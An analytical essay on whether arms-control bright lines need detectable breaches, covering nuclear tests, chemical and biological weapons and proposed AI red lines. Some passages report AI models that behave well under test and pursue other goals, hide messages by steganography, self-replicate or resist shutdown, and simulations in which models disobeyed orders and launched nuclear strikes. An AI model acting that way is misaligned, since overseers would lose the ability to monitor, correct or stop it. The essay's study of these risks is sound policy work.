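# Whether Bright-Line Prohibitions Need Detectable Breaches: Nuclear Tests, Chemical Weapons and AI

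## What a bright line is, and what it takes to detect a breach

A bright line is a prohibition clear enough that an act either crosses it or does not. The phrase comes from American law, where judges contrast bright-line rules, such as a speed limit, with looser standards, such as a duty to take reasonable care. States have drawn bright lines against poison gas, germ weapons and nuclear test explosions. When a state or group declares such a line to others, people usually call it a red line. In the past few years, scientists, former ministers and campaign groups have proposed red lines for artificial intelligence (AI).

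An act that crosses a bright line is a breach, whether or not anyone notices, and a trace is any effect of a breach that someone outside could observe. A nuclear test leaves an unmistakable trace. When North Korea exploded a nuclear device under a mountain in September 2017, seismic stations on several continents recorded the shock within minutes. Suppose a treaty also forbade training AI models above a certain size, and a company or ministry did it anyway. Training means running calculations on thousands of specialised chips until the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, settle into useful values. The trace would be ambiguous, because the building would draw power and give off heat much as it would if the same chips were answering customers' questions, and the product would be a computer file. Someone who altered the finished model's weights might leave no trace at all. Can restraint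 hold when a breach leaves an ambiguous trace or none?

### Why simple limits are easier to keep

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied bargaining between armed rivals, gave the best-known account of why all-or-nothing limits last. One of his cases in *Arms and Influence* (1966) was poison gas in the Second World War. Britain and Germany both held large stocks, and neither used them on the battlefield. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 already banned the use of gas, but Schelling's explanation did not depend on the law. Enemies at war seldom get to negotiate rules, so each has to guess which limit the other will respect and act on the guess. "No gas" stands out among the possible limits. The others include gas against soldiers only, gas by the defender only, and gas after a warning. Because any of these might be sensible, two sides guessing separately would probably guess differently.

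Limits of degree can also lead to disagreements after both sides have accepted them. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons. In the 1980s American officials accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, and seismologists disputed the charge, because an explosion of a given size shakes some kinds of rock more than others. The argument was over how large the tests were, since nobody questioned whether they had taken place.

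A ban on all nuclear tests is a simpler line than the 150-kiloton limit, but it is harder to police at its edge. It covers explosions so small that seismographs may miss them, especially if the tester muffles the shot in a large cavity (decoupling). Seismographs would not have missed a breach of the 150-kiloton limit, because any such explosion would have been enormous. Schelling was concerned with how two sides recognise a limit, and he took for granted that each would notice a breach by the other, as it would notice a mustard-gas shell.

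Proposals for AI face the same trade-off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is meant to prevent the creation of any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. "No superintelligence" is as simple a rule as "no gas", but no inspector could check it, and the first clear proof of a breach might be the catastrophe itself. The draft therefore limits training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) and treats any unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt at superintelligence. Inspectors could measure compute, but the limit is one of degree, and Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. They add that, on past trends, better algorithms cut the calculation needed for a given ability about threefold each year.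 A fixed limit would therefore allow more capable AI over time, which is one reason they would restrict research as well.

Lines drawn in words have a similar difficulty. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post that the OECD hosts without endorsing, contains a sensible procedure for drawing them. Drafters identify what is plainly acceptable and what is plainly unacceptable, then work through cases to narrow the grey area in between. This works well for self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself without human approval, because copying is an identifiable act. It works poorly for "power-seeking", because it is unclear whether a system that acquires more computing power to finish a user's harmless task has crossed the line.

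### From breach to consequence

A clear line helps observers judge what they have seen, but enforcing it takes several steps, each of which has failed at least once. The breach must leave a trace, and somebody must notice it (detection). Somebody must then establish that the trace came from a prohibited act (identification) and who committed the act (attribution). Accusers usually need evidence they can show in public, and other governments must be willing to respond to it.

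In 2018 twin girls were born from embryos whose genes the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had edited. A stranger could not have known this by looking at the babies, and the world learned of it from a reporter and from He himself. Iraq's secret uranium-enrichment work in the 1980s did leave traces, in buildings, equipment and staff. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited the Tuwaitha site, where some of the work took place, but did not detect it until after the Gulf War of 1991. In September 1979 an American Vela satellite recorded a double flash, the usual signature of a nuclear explosion, over the southern oceans, but its cause is still disputed. A White House panel of scientists judged that it was probably not a nuclear explosion, while many intelligence analysts thought that it was.

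Attribution can fail for reasons unrelated to science. After the sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, in August 2013, United Nations inspectors confirmed the agent within weeks, but their mandate did not allow them to name the attacker. An accusation can also lack public proof. In May 2019, the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said Russia was probably conducting very small nuclear tests, but he published no evidence. Russia denied it, and outsiders could not tell who was right. Even a confirmed breach may bring no response. United Nations specialists confirmed in the 1980s that Iraq was using chemical weapons against Iran, but the Security Council imposed no sanctions.

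A response needs all six links to hold, so a moderate weakness at each greatly lowers the chance of one. If each link held four times out of five, independently of the others, only about one breach in four would get any response.

AI makes breaches hard to identify as well as hard to detect. The Tribune's opinion article *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* points out that the hotline Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 worked because both governments knew what a nuclear incident looked like. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to open a channel for AI incidents, but they have no shared definition of such an incident.

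Autonomous systems make attribution harder. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, whose proposals appear in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, argues that such a system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control. A country under cyberattack might know whose system was responsible but not whether that government had ordered the attack. Sisson's co-author Tianjiao Jiang, of Fudan University, wants a military hotline on which one side could tell the other that an operation was accidental. The other side would have to decide, perhaps within minutes, whether to believe it.

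### What a breach of an AI prohibition would show

The best-known list of proposed prohibitions accompanies the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two civil-society organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched at the United Nations in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of Nobel or Turing prizes. The organisers define red lines as specific prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. They endorse no particular list, but they offer examples in two groups, limits on what people may do with AI and limits on what AI systems may do. These groups classify rules by whom or what they restrain. Detecting breaches requires classifying rules by what an outsider could observe if they were broken.

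Some prohibitions concern large-scale physical activity. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and require any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to sit in a monitored facility. They think this is practical because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. Intelligence agencies and police could look for hidden chips through sales records, power consumption, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Breaches of the draft's restrictions on research would be much harder to detect, because ideas leave fewer physical traces. To find them, Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, informants and the fact that few people, probably thousands or tens of thousands, have the necessary skills.

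Other prohibitions concern acts in the world. The campaign's examples include autonomous attacks on critical infrastructure, systems that deceive users into thinking they are talking to a human, and handing nuclear launch authority to AI. The victim of a cyberattack often knows that something is wrong, even without knowing who did it. Users fooled by a chatbot posing as a human do not notice the deception, but anyone can test a public chatbot by asking whether it is human.

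Delegated launch authority belongs in this class only because of its consequences. The prohibited step is a change to procedure or software inside a state's most secret systems, and there might be no visible sign of it until missiles flew. Seventy-six experts discussed such prohibitions at a closed session in London in December 2025, part of a conference series called the Athens Roundtable. The Future Society's report on the session, *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, does not claim to state a consensus. It describes a further problem, which is that outsiders can hardly tell whether a human who formally approves each step is weighing the decision or merely rubber-stamping it.

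The remaining prohibitions concern properties of a model. The campaign's examples include systems that can replicate themselves without authorisation and systems that nobody could shut down immediately. Participants in the London session discussed a ban on deploying models capable of steganography, which means hiding messages in innocent-looking text. A model with a forbidden ability is a file on a disk that looks like any other from outside. Even an inspector with full access may learn too little, because a system might behave well under test and pursue other goals the rest of the time, as some participants warned, and current monitoring tools might miss it.

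A single rule can fall into two of these classes. For example, a rule might forbid AI systems to help anyone make a biological weapon. Giving a forbidden answer is an act, but only the user sees it, and a user who wanted the weapon will not report it. The ability to give the answer is a property of the model, and testers can probe for it before release.

Perhaps a bright line need not depend on catching breaches. The post on the OECD's site would require developers to prove in advance that a system will stay within the line, much as the operator of a nuclear plant must demonstrate a very low risk of failure before starting it up. According to the post, developers of systems built on large language models probably cannot do so today. The inner workings of these systems are opaque, and people search deliberately for inputs that defeat the safeguards, so a low average error rate is weak evidence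 that a system will stay within the line. A regulator who applied the rule strictly would have to keep such systems off the market. The rule eases the detection problem with developers who submit their models for approval, but not with a laboratory that never applies.

### Where the proposed lines stand

None of this is yet a treaty. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to reach an agreement on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. Its organisers also suggested more modest outcomes for that date, either the start of a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement launching them. By early December 2026 governments had not reached the agreement and seemed likely to miss the date. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still asking states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a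 year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that states needed to agree on common methods to evaluate and verify the risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Britain hopes for a pact among the G20 countries at a summit in November 2027, according to Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*.

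Governments came closest in September, when leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The United States and China did not sign. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, with little more success. At a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November, countries agreed to two more years of talks but did not commit to binding rules (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

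The United States and China have agreed on one AI rule that resembles a bright line, and it is among the hardest to check. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the American account, Donald Trump and Xi went further on 19 November 2026 and agreed that humans must take part in all major military decisions. The Chinese account mentioned keeping AI under human control but named no limits on military systems, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report on volny.centrum.cz. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

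The table compares AI cases with older ones. The delays are rough estimates, and those in the last two rows are conjecture, since no treaty yet forbids either act.

| Case | Trace outside | Likely observer | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underground nuclear test | Seismic waves, sometimes radioactive gas | Seismic stations, air samplers | Minutes for the shock, days or weeks for the gas |
| Gas attack | Casualties, residues in soil and blood | Victims and doctors, then inspectors | Hours for the attack, months or years for the culprit |
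| Secret chemical plant | Purchases of ingredients, waste, talkative staff | Intelligence services, defectors, inspectors | Years |
| Germ-line editing (heritable changes to human genes) | Almost none until someone talks or tests a child's DNA | Colleagues, journalists | Months, possibly never |
| Large AI training run | Power use, heat, chip purchases | Satellites, suppliers, whistleblowers | Perhaps weeks or months; the purpose may stay unclear |
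| Altered model weights | None, unless the model's behaviour changes in use | Insiders, testers with access | Unknown, possibly never |

Writers on arms control disagree about how much the last column matters. One view is that restraint lasts only where rivals can detect breaches, because a government that cannot check will assume the worst and prepare to cheat too. Another is that moral revulsion, law, habit or a lack of military usefulness can keep states from crossing a line that nobody watches closely. A third is that the response to a discovered breach matters most, because a violator who expects no penalty has little reason to care about being caught.

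## The view that restraint needs breaches that can be seen

Many arms control specialists think a state keeps a limit mainly because its rivals would notice a breach and respond. An unnoticed breach would bring the state no penalty, and rivals who see this have a reason to cheat first, even if both sides would have preferred to keep the limit. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, adds that poor monitoring reduces the chance of stopping a cheat in time.

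### How much detection is enough

Game theorists formalize this argument with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In a single round, each of two players gains by cheating whatever the other does, although both do better if both keep the bargain than if both cheat. When the game is repeated, players have a reason to keep the bargain, because one who cheats now may lose the other's cooperation later.

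Take two states that have agreed to stop testing a weapon. Let g be what a state gains in a year by testing secretly, and p the chance that the other side catches it that year. If the other side does catch it, cooperation ends for good, and the cheat is worse off by L in every later year. Governments care less about the future than about the present, so let d be the weight they give to next year relative to this one. With d = 0.9, a loss next year counts for 90% of its size, a loss the year after for 81%, and so on. The whole stream of losses is worth dL + d²L + d³L and so on, which adds up to dL/(1 − d). The cheat suffers this only with probability p, so honesty pays if

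p × dL/(1 − d) ≥ g, which is the same as p ≥ g(1 − d)/(dL).

The same condition rules out cheating year after year, because a cheat who has escaped notice faces an identical choice the next year.

With d = 0.9, the stream of losses is worth 9L. If a year's gain from cheating equals a year's loss from the breakdown (g = L), p need only be 0.11. At that rate the other side would take nine years on average to catch a persistent cheat, and few treaty negotiators would consider that good monitoring. If g is 5L, p must be at least 0.56. If g is 10L, p would have to be 1.11, which is impossible, so even perfect monitoring would not deter cheating.

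The result depends heavily on how much a government cares about the future. A leader who gives next year only half the weight of this one (d = 0.5) would be deterred from a breach with g = L only if detection were certain. Delayed detection also weakens deterrence. Suppose d is 0.9 again and monitors are certain to catch the cheat, but only after ten years. The cheat collects ten years of gains before losing anything, so the threat deters only if g is less than about 0.54L. Certain detection within a year deters any gain up to 9L.

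### False alarms

The formula leaves out mistakes. Seismologists may take an earthquake for an explosion, and an intelligence agency may take a fertiliser plant for a weapons plant. Let f be the chance, in any year, that the other side wrongly concludes that an honest state has cheated and ends cooperation. The condition becomes

p ≥ f + g(1 − d + df)/(dL).

With d = 0.9 and g = L, one false alarm every twenty years raises the required chance of detection from 0.11 to 0.21, and one every ten years raises it to 0.31. Even an honest state risks losing the other side's cooperation, so honesty brings a smaller reward. The cooperation is also worth less because it will probably not last. Monitors can avoid false alarms by demanding stronger evidence, but they will then miss more real breaches.

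Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed how an arrangement can survive such errors. They studied cartels, groups of firms that hold down output to keep prices high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce, and the price falls both when a member secretly overproduces and when customers buy less. In James Friedman's 1971 model, firms responded to a suspicious fall in price by competing permanently. In Green and Porter's model, firms instead agree on a trigger price. When the market price drops below it, they all compete for a fixed period and then go back to restricting output.

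In this model no firm ever cheats, and every firm knows that. Price wars, which are meant to punish cheating, still break out whenever demand is weak enough. The firms cannot agree to ignore low prices, because a firm could then profit by overproducing without fear of punishment. In Green and Porter's worked example, the price falls below the trigger in 2.5% of normal weeks and each price war lasts ten weeks, so the cartel spends about a fifth of its time in price wars. Porter's estimates for the American railway cartel of the 1880s came close to these figures.

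Governments could copy the cartel and make their penalties temporary, so that a mistaken accusation does less damage, but temporary penalties also deter less. Leaving false alarms aside, with d = 0.9 and g = L, a three-year penalty would raise the required chance of detection to 0.41, and a one-year penalty would not be enough even if detection were certain. Green and Porter also note that a cartel does best if it gives up some profit in normal times, because price wars can then be rarer and shorter. The counterpart in arms control would be a looser limit that each side has less reason to break.

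Unlike these firms, governments can question a suspect, ask for an inspection, and penalise one offender without ending cooperation with everyone else. But the firms in the model all see the same price, whereas evidence in arms control often comes from secret intelligence, as in the American accusation against Russia in 2019. Other governments then have no common signal to act on.

### Warning from preparations

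A government may also learn of a coming breach from a rival's preparations. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained when this is possible. The security dilemma is that the weapons a state buys for its own protection often frighten its neighbours, who then arm too. Jervis argued that the dilemma almost disappears if weapons for attack can be told apart from weapons for defence, and if defence is at least as strong as attack. Peaceful states can then recognise one another. An aggressor must first build offensive weapons, which usually takes time and is hard to disguise, so its neighbours get a warning and need not keep large forces in the meantime.

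Jervis admitted that the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons often fails. Anti-aircraft missiles look purely defensive, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. Governments also misread one another. At the London naval conference of 1930, the United States refused to let Japan have 70% as many heavy cruisers as the American fleet and insisted on 60%. A Japanese spokesman concluded that the Americans wanted to keep the option of attacking. Companies buy chips and build data centers every month for ordinary business, so if a state did the same to prepare to break a limit on AI training, the purchases alone would give its rivals little warning.

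How much certainty a government needs depends on how badly another state's cheating could hurt it. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could leave minor upheavals on the Continent alone, because it was an island and could respond once an aggressor's intentions were clear. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and wanted the right to intervene early. Americans divided in a similar way over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country could tolerate the Soviet Union getting ahead for a while. Supporters thought that if the Soviets had the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

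People who expect superintelligence to settle the balance of power permanently are in Austria's position. They cannot wait for clear evidence, so they would want monitoring that catches a rival early and would act on weaker signs. By Green and Porter's reasoning, they would also punish the innocent more often. Jervis thought inspections would help where each side is ready to comply if the other does. He also thought it would help to divide a large bargain into small steps, because each betrayal would then gain the betrayer little and do the other side little harm. That might not help with an AI project that produces most of its advantage in the final step.

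### The nuclear record

Nuclear treaties are the best test of these ideas, because states have monitored them in several different ways for more than fifty years. Baker sorted the treaties into those against the spread of nuclear weapons, those limiting American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and those against testing. In each group, the strongest monitoring system in wide use had no known major failure. For the spread of weapons, this was the International Atomic Energy Agency's system under its Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites at short notice. For arsenals, it was the inspections, data exchanges and satellites of the three most closely monitored treaties. For testing, it was the International Monitoring System. Baker counted only a few serious attempts to cheat under these systems, and all of them were discovered.

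Weaker systems did worse, and their failures support the view that states cheat where nobody is looking. The agency's older safeguards focused on the material and buildings that governments had declared. Baker found no state that had tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under these safeguards. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret facilities instead, and the inspectors missed them.

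Iraq came closest to an exception. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to extract bomb material from reactor fuel under the agency's safeguards, but the Gulf War interrupted the work. A government that expects war within months gives very little weight to the future (a very low d), so the later consequences of discovery hardly restrain it.

The good results are less conclusive than they look, partly because a breach that nobody has discovered cannot appear on a list of known failures. The Additional Protocol dates only from the late 1990s, and Baker calls it nearly untested against secret weapons work. Governments also choose whether to accept it, and one that wants a bomb may decline, so some of the good record may reflect which states sign up. In 2021 the agency still could not rule out undeclared material or activities in 60 of the 132 states that had accepted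 it.

The clearest accusation of cheating under a closely monitored treaty concerns the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Twenty-six years after it took effect, the United States accused Russia of secretly developing and testing a banned missile, and later withdrew from the treaty. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate, though how quickly it worked is unclear. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so the case is mainly evidence about satellites and other intelligence.

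The superpowers' arms treaties also support this view, since negotiators mostly limited what they could check. In the talks that led to the first strategic arms agreements in 1972, the Soviet Union rejected inspections for fear of espionage, so each side relied on its own satellites, which could count missile silos but not warheads in storage. Later treaties brought inspectors, but *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) notes that the emphasis stayed on dismantling missiles and bombers rather than warheads. Close examination of a warhead could reveal its design. New START, which expired in February 2026, did limit deployed warheads, and inspectors could count them on the missiles.

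### The same argument about AI

Several writers on AI treaties start from the premise that restraint depends on being able to detect breaches. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues compare states that cannot check one another to players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, who may have to pass up a bargain that both want. Better monitoring can therefore make new agreements possible. Their example is the INF Treaty, which new ways of verifying missiles helped bring about.

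Harack and colleagues estimate that states could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources for a common project. They expect that rules about the calculations inside data centers could become verifiable after about five years of serious effort, but that detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would still be hard to check then. Most of the checking would need the cooperation of the state being checked, because outsiders cannot reliably learn what it is computing. The researchers made pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will learn to spread training across many small data centers and that algorithms may improve quickly.

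Scher and colleagues treat verification as a condition of their proposed ban on superintelligence. Because the United States and China do not trust each other, the draft lets each government check compliance independently, to its own satisfaction. It would also forbid research that endangers monitoring, even if that research did not bring superintelligence closer. They argue for moving soon because reliable monitoring may become impossible if powerful chips spread widely or supply chains become less concentrated.

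Others think people inside the laboratories could do much of the monitoring. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes inspectors who would work alongside laboratory staff, question them and examine the hardware. According to the article, carrying out an unapproved training run unnoticed would be about as hard as getting a plane off a runway without the air-traffic controller seeing it.

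Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, are more pessimistic about verifying finished models. They compare the problem with one under the INF Treaty, which banned the SS-20 missile but permitted the similar-looking SS-25. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, which were arranged differently in each missile. Trained experts could repeat the measurement and compare it with an agreed standard. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable way to establish what an AI system will do. Researchers who try to reverse-engineer neural networks cannot yet produce evidence that all other AI experts would accept. They add that decades of negotiation have produced no formal system for verifying the ban on biological weapons, and that civilian and military purposes are even harder to tell apart in software than in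 biology. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* reported the argument and went further, concluding that verification has to work before any agreement can rely on it.

The comparison with neutron detection is partly unfair. The detector showed inspectors which missile was in front of them. It could not show whether a Soviet crew would ever fire it, and no treaty required them to find out. Fujimoto and Benz want evidence about a model's future behaviour, which is a much harder standard. A limit on chips or computing is closer to the missile case, and they suggest monitoring how much computing states use for military AI. That would work only if more computing reliably meant more dangerous military systems, which they offer as an untested hypothesis. Their contrast does hold for a rule against a particular ability or tendency in a model.

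### What has to be true for the argument to work

Detection matters only if a state would gain from cheating. In the Moscow Treaty of 2002, the United States and Russia promised to cut their deployed strategic warheads, but the treaty had no verification system of its own. American intelligence agencies doubted that they could confidently check Russian compliance without the older START inspections. They expected Russia to comply anyway, because its arsenal was so expensive to maintain. In the formula, g was below zero, so Russia would comply at any value of p. Defenders of verification can reply that such a treaty restrains nobody. Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms-control expert, called the Moscow Treaty "domestic political theater".

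Monitoring can still be useful when cheating brings no gain. Jervis illustrated this with Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag to a rabbit, but he will chase the rabbit if he doubts the others will stay. Inspection reassures such players that the others are still at their posts. The numerical condition for p does not apply to them, because they need enough confidence in their partners, which might come from something other than inspection.

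The p in the formula is the cheat's own estimate of the chance of detection. Baker assumes that when stakes are high, experts will study a monitoring system closely enough for everyone to recognise a weak one. If that is wrong, a poor system could deter cheats who overrate it, and a good one could fail to deter those who doubt it.

Detection has to bring a penalty, and the American strategist Fred Iklé based his 1961 criticism of test-ban negotiators on this point. If other states punish only half of the breaches they detect, the required detection rate p doubles. With d = 0.9, it becomes 0.22 when g = L, and no detection rate is enough when g = 5L. Detection did not stop North Korea, a case in Baker's review. Soon after North Korea accepted safeguards, inspectors found that it had processed more plutonium than it had declared, but it still built the bomb after years of diplomacy.

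The formula also assumes that a government decides whether to cheat. Fujimoto and Benz point to simulations from about 2023 to 2025 in which researchers cast language models as national decision-makers or military agents. Some of the models disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes. The simulations raise the possibility that a government could break an agreement without intending to, though they do not establish how a fielded military system would behave. Threatening that government with penalties might make it supervise its systems more carefully, but it would not deter the systems themselves.

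Finally, the contest has to continue after the breach, because the punishment for cheating is what the cheat loses in later years. A government that expected the first superintelligence to give it permanent dominance would see a very large g and little or no L. No value of p would deter it, so monitoring would help only if others could use the warning to stop the project before it was finished.

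## The view that restraint can hold without reliable detection

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up its biological weapons. No treaty required this, and American intelligence agencies could not reliably tell whether the Soviet Union would follow. The weapons probably worked, since field trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that aircraft spraying germs could infect people across a very large area. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, thought their effectiveness was a reason to give them up, because a rich country with nuclear weapons had little to gain from perfecting a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy.

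Decisions like Nixon's are the best support for the view that restraint can hold without reliable detection. In these cases, the gain from cheating (g in the previous section's formula) was small or negative. That can happen when a weapon has little use, leaders find it shameful, their own officers and scientists would resist, or domestic law makes it a crime.

### Why most states comply most of the time

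Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, made this case for treaties in general. They conceded that nobody can measure how often states comply. Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no sensible way to weigh the breaches against the compliance. They therefore assumed that states generally tend to comply, and defended this assumption as more useful to people who draft and run treaties than the assumption that states cheat whenever it benefits them.

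Chayes and Chayes gave several reasons to find it plausible that states tend to comply with treaties. Officials have little time, so they seldom recalculate the costs and benefits of a policy already in place. Once a treaty has become the rule in a ministry, anyone who wants to break it has to persuade colleagues whose routines depend on it. Treaties also tend to suit the states that sign them, because no state has to sign, and years of bargaining within and between governments shape the terms. Governments also feel bound by what they have signed. Chayes and Chayes doubted that foreign ministries would word treaties so carefully if they did not expect to be constrained by them.

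They thought that deliberate violations were rare and that most apparent breaches came from vague wording, from governments unable to carry out what they had promised, or from the time that large social changes take.

Chayes and Chayes give an example of a limit that a rival could not check. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to test parts of a space-based missile defence system. Congress insisted that the tests respect the traditional reading of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which forbade testing components of such a system. The Defense Department set up a legal unit, nominally independent of the programme, to check every proposed test against detailed internal rules. A test usually passed because the device was too weak to work as a real component. The testers knew this, but outsiders could not necessarily see it, and Soviet lawyers never saw the secret rules. Chayes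 and Chayes report that the programme nevertheless kept to them, but add that the United States would probably not have accepted a similar assurance from Moscow.

The two authors objected to punishment far more than to monitoring. They wanted treaties to make behaviour more transparent, and argued that a high chance of discovery would deter a planned violation even if nobody expected sanctions. Their argument therefore supports restraint without penalties better than it supports restraint without detection.

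### Weapons that governments are ashamed to use

In *Norms and Deterrence*, Price and Tannenwald asked why states had so rarely used gas and had not used nuclear weapons since 1945. The usual explanation is fear of retaliation in kind, so they looked for cases where that risk was small. The United States had a near-monopoly on nuclear weapons for about ten years after the Second World War, but did not use them in Korea or in the crises over Berlin and Dien Bien Phu, the French base in Vietnam that fell in 1954. France did not use gas in Algeria, where its opponents had none.

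Price and Tannenwald also reject the idea that gas was simply useless, because military staffs had often judged it useful. They argue that decades of legal and moral condemnation set gas apart from other weapons that killed as horribly. The condemnation kept armies from making gas a standard weapon long before any leader had to decide whether to use it. Their lack of preparation then became a further obstacle, including in the Second World War.

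They did not claim that morality explained everything. American nuclear restraint was also partly luck and partly deterrence. Researchers still disagree about how much each factor mattered, according to *Nuclear Shibboleths*, a review of the field, and many now test the explanations with survey experiments and simulated crises. Some results suggest that the taboo is weaker than it looks. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found in 2017 that most Americans they surveyed would approve of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city if it spared the United States an invasion with many American deaths. In *Unthinkable and Tragic*, Dolan (2013) argues that a taboo can stop restraining people when it conflicts with another moral demand, citing General George Marshall's 1945 proposal to use gas against Japan.

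More basically, the taboo cases cannot show what states would do if nobody were likely to find out, though they do show that states can hold back without fear of retaliation in kind. Everyone would have known if the United States had dropped an atomic bomb on Korea, and a leader who feared disgrace could have been sure of it.

### How much do treaties ask?

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states usually comply but disputed what this proves. They imagined a school board member who wants to cut the music budget. She attends concerts in her own district, where the orchestras have lost most of their rehearsals, and in a neighbouring district that has kept them. She hears equally few mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals waste money, overlooking the possibility that her district's orchestras have switched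 to easier pieces.

States also choose which agreements to make. Downs and colleagues measured the depth of a treaty by how much it changes what states would have done without it. In their model, two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to cut them, and each can punish cheating by suspending the agreement. Deeper cuts bring larger benefits, but the temptation to cheat grows faster. Suspending the agreement for two periods is enough to enforce a 5% cut, but even permanent suspension, the harshest punishment, can sustain a cut of at most about 37%. Perfect compliance with a 5% cut therefore would not show whether the countries could sustain a 40% cut.

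Many arms treaties look shallow by this measure. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms froze American and Soviet land-based missile launchers at numbers that both sides had already built or were building. The second agreement, signed in 1979, allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50% to 70%. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required much more, and the signatories broke it repeatedly. According to one historian whom Downs and colleagues cite, the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations.

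Downs and colleagues' best evidence comes from oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and actual discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. The rules then required separate tanks for ballast water, so that ships would no longer carry it in oily cargo tanks. Almost every owner complied, although the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space. Downs and colleagues credit the penalties, since a port could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day. But the new rule was also much easier to check, because a port inspector can see whether a ship has the tanks, while hardly anyone sees what it discharges in mid-ocean.

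The objection leaves some room for restraint without detection. Downs and colleagues acknowledge that the treaties of the late 1980s and early 1990s made deep cuts to missiles and conventional forces in Europe without provisions for punishment. They suspect these treaties were easier than they look, because the Soviet system that had built the weapons was collapsing. They also accept that new ideas and changes in prices have done more for cooperation, at least in trade, than enforcement has. But they object that governments do not know how to produce such changes on purpose.

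### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention is the main test, because it is a deep prohibition on something that states can do in secret. It opened for signature in 1972, took effect in March 1975 and has nearly 190 parties. They promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The line depends on purpose, so a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine. The convention has a small support office in Geneva but no inspectors. Since 1987 parties have been politically committed to exchanging information each year, but many do not. A party that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

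The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that held the convention's official texts, expanded its germ weapons programme as the ban took effect. In about 1973 it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make drugs and vaccines and did some real medical work. At its height the programme, including the military laboratories, employed perhaps 60,000 people, who worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases.

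Mistrust helped to sustain the programme. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director before he moved to the United States in 1992, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues never believed Nixon and assumed the Americans had only hidden their work better. An inspection system that both sides trusted might have reassured them, though it might have made no difference to the generals who wanted the weapons.

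In April 1979 anthrax spores from the programme escaped from a military compound in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a city of more than a million people, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Émigrés' reports reached the West within months, and in March 1980 the United States asked Moscow for an explanation. The Soviet government repeated its story and in 1988 sent doctors to America to present it. Meselson and other Western scientists found it plausible.

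American credibility had also suffered. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins that its allies in Laos and Cambodia had dropped as "yellow rain". Meselson and others found that samples of the yellow spots consisted largely of bee droppings. The dispute never fully ended, and it made later accusations easier to dismiss.

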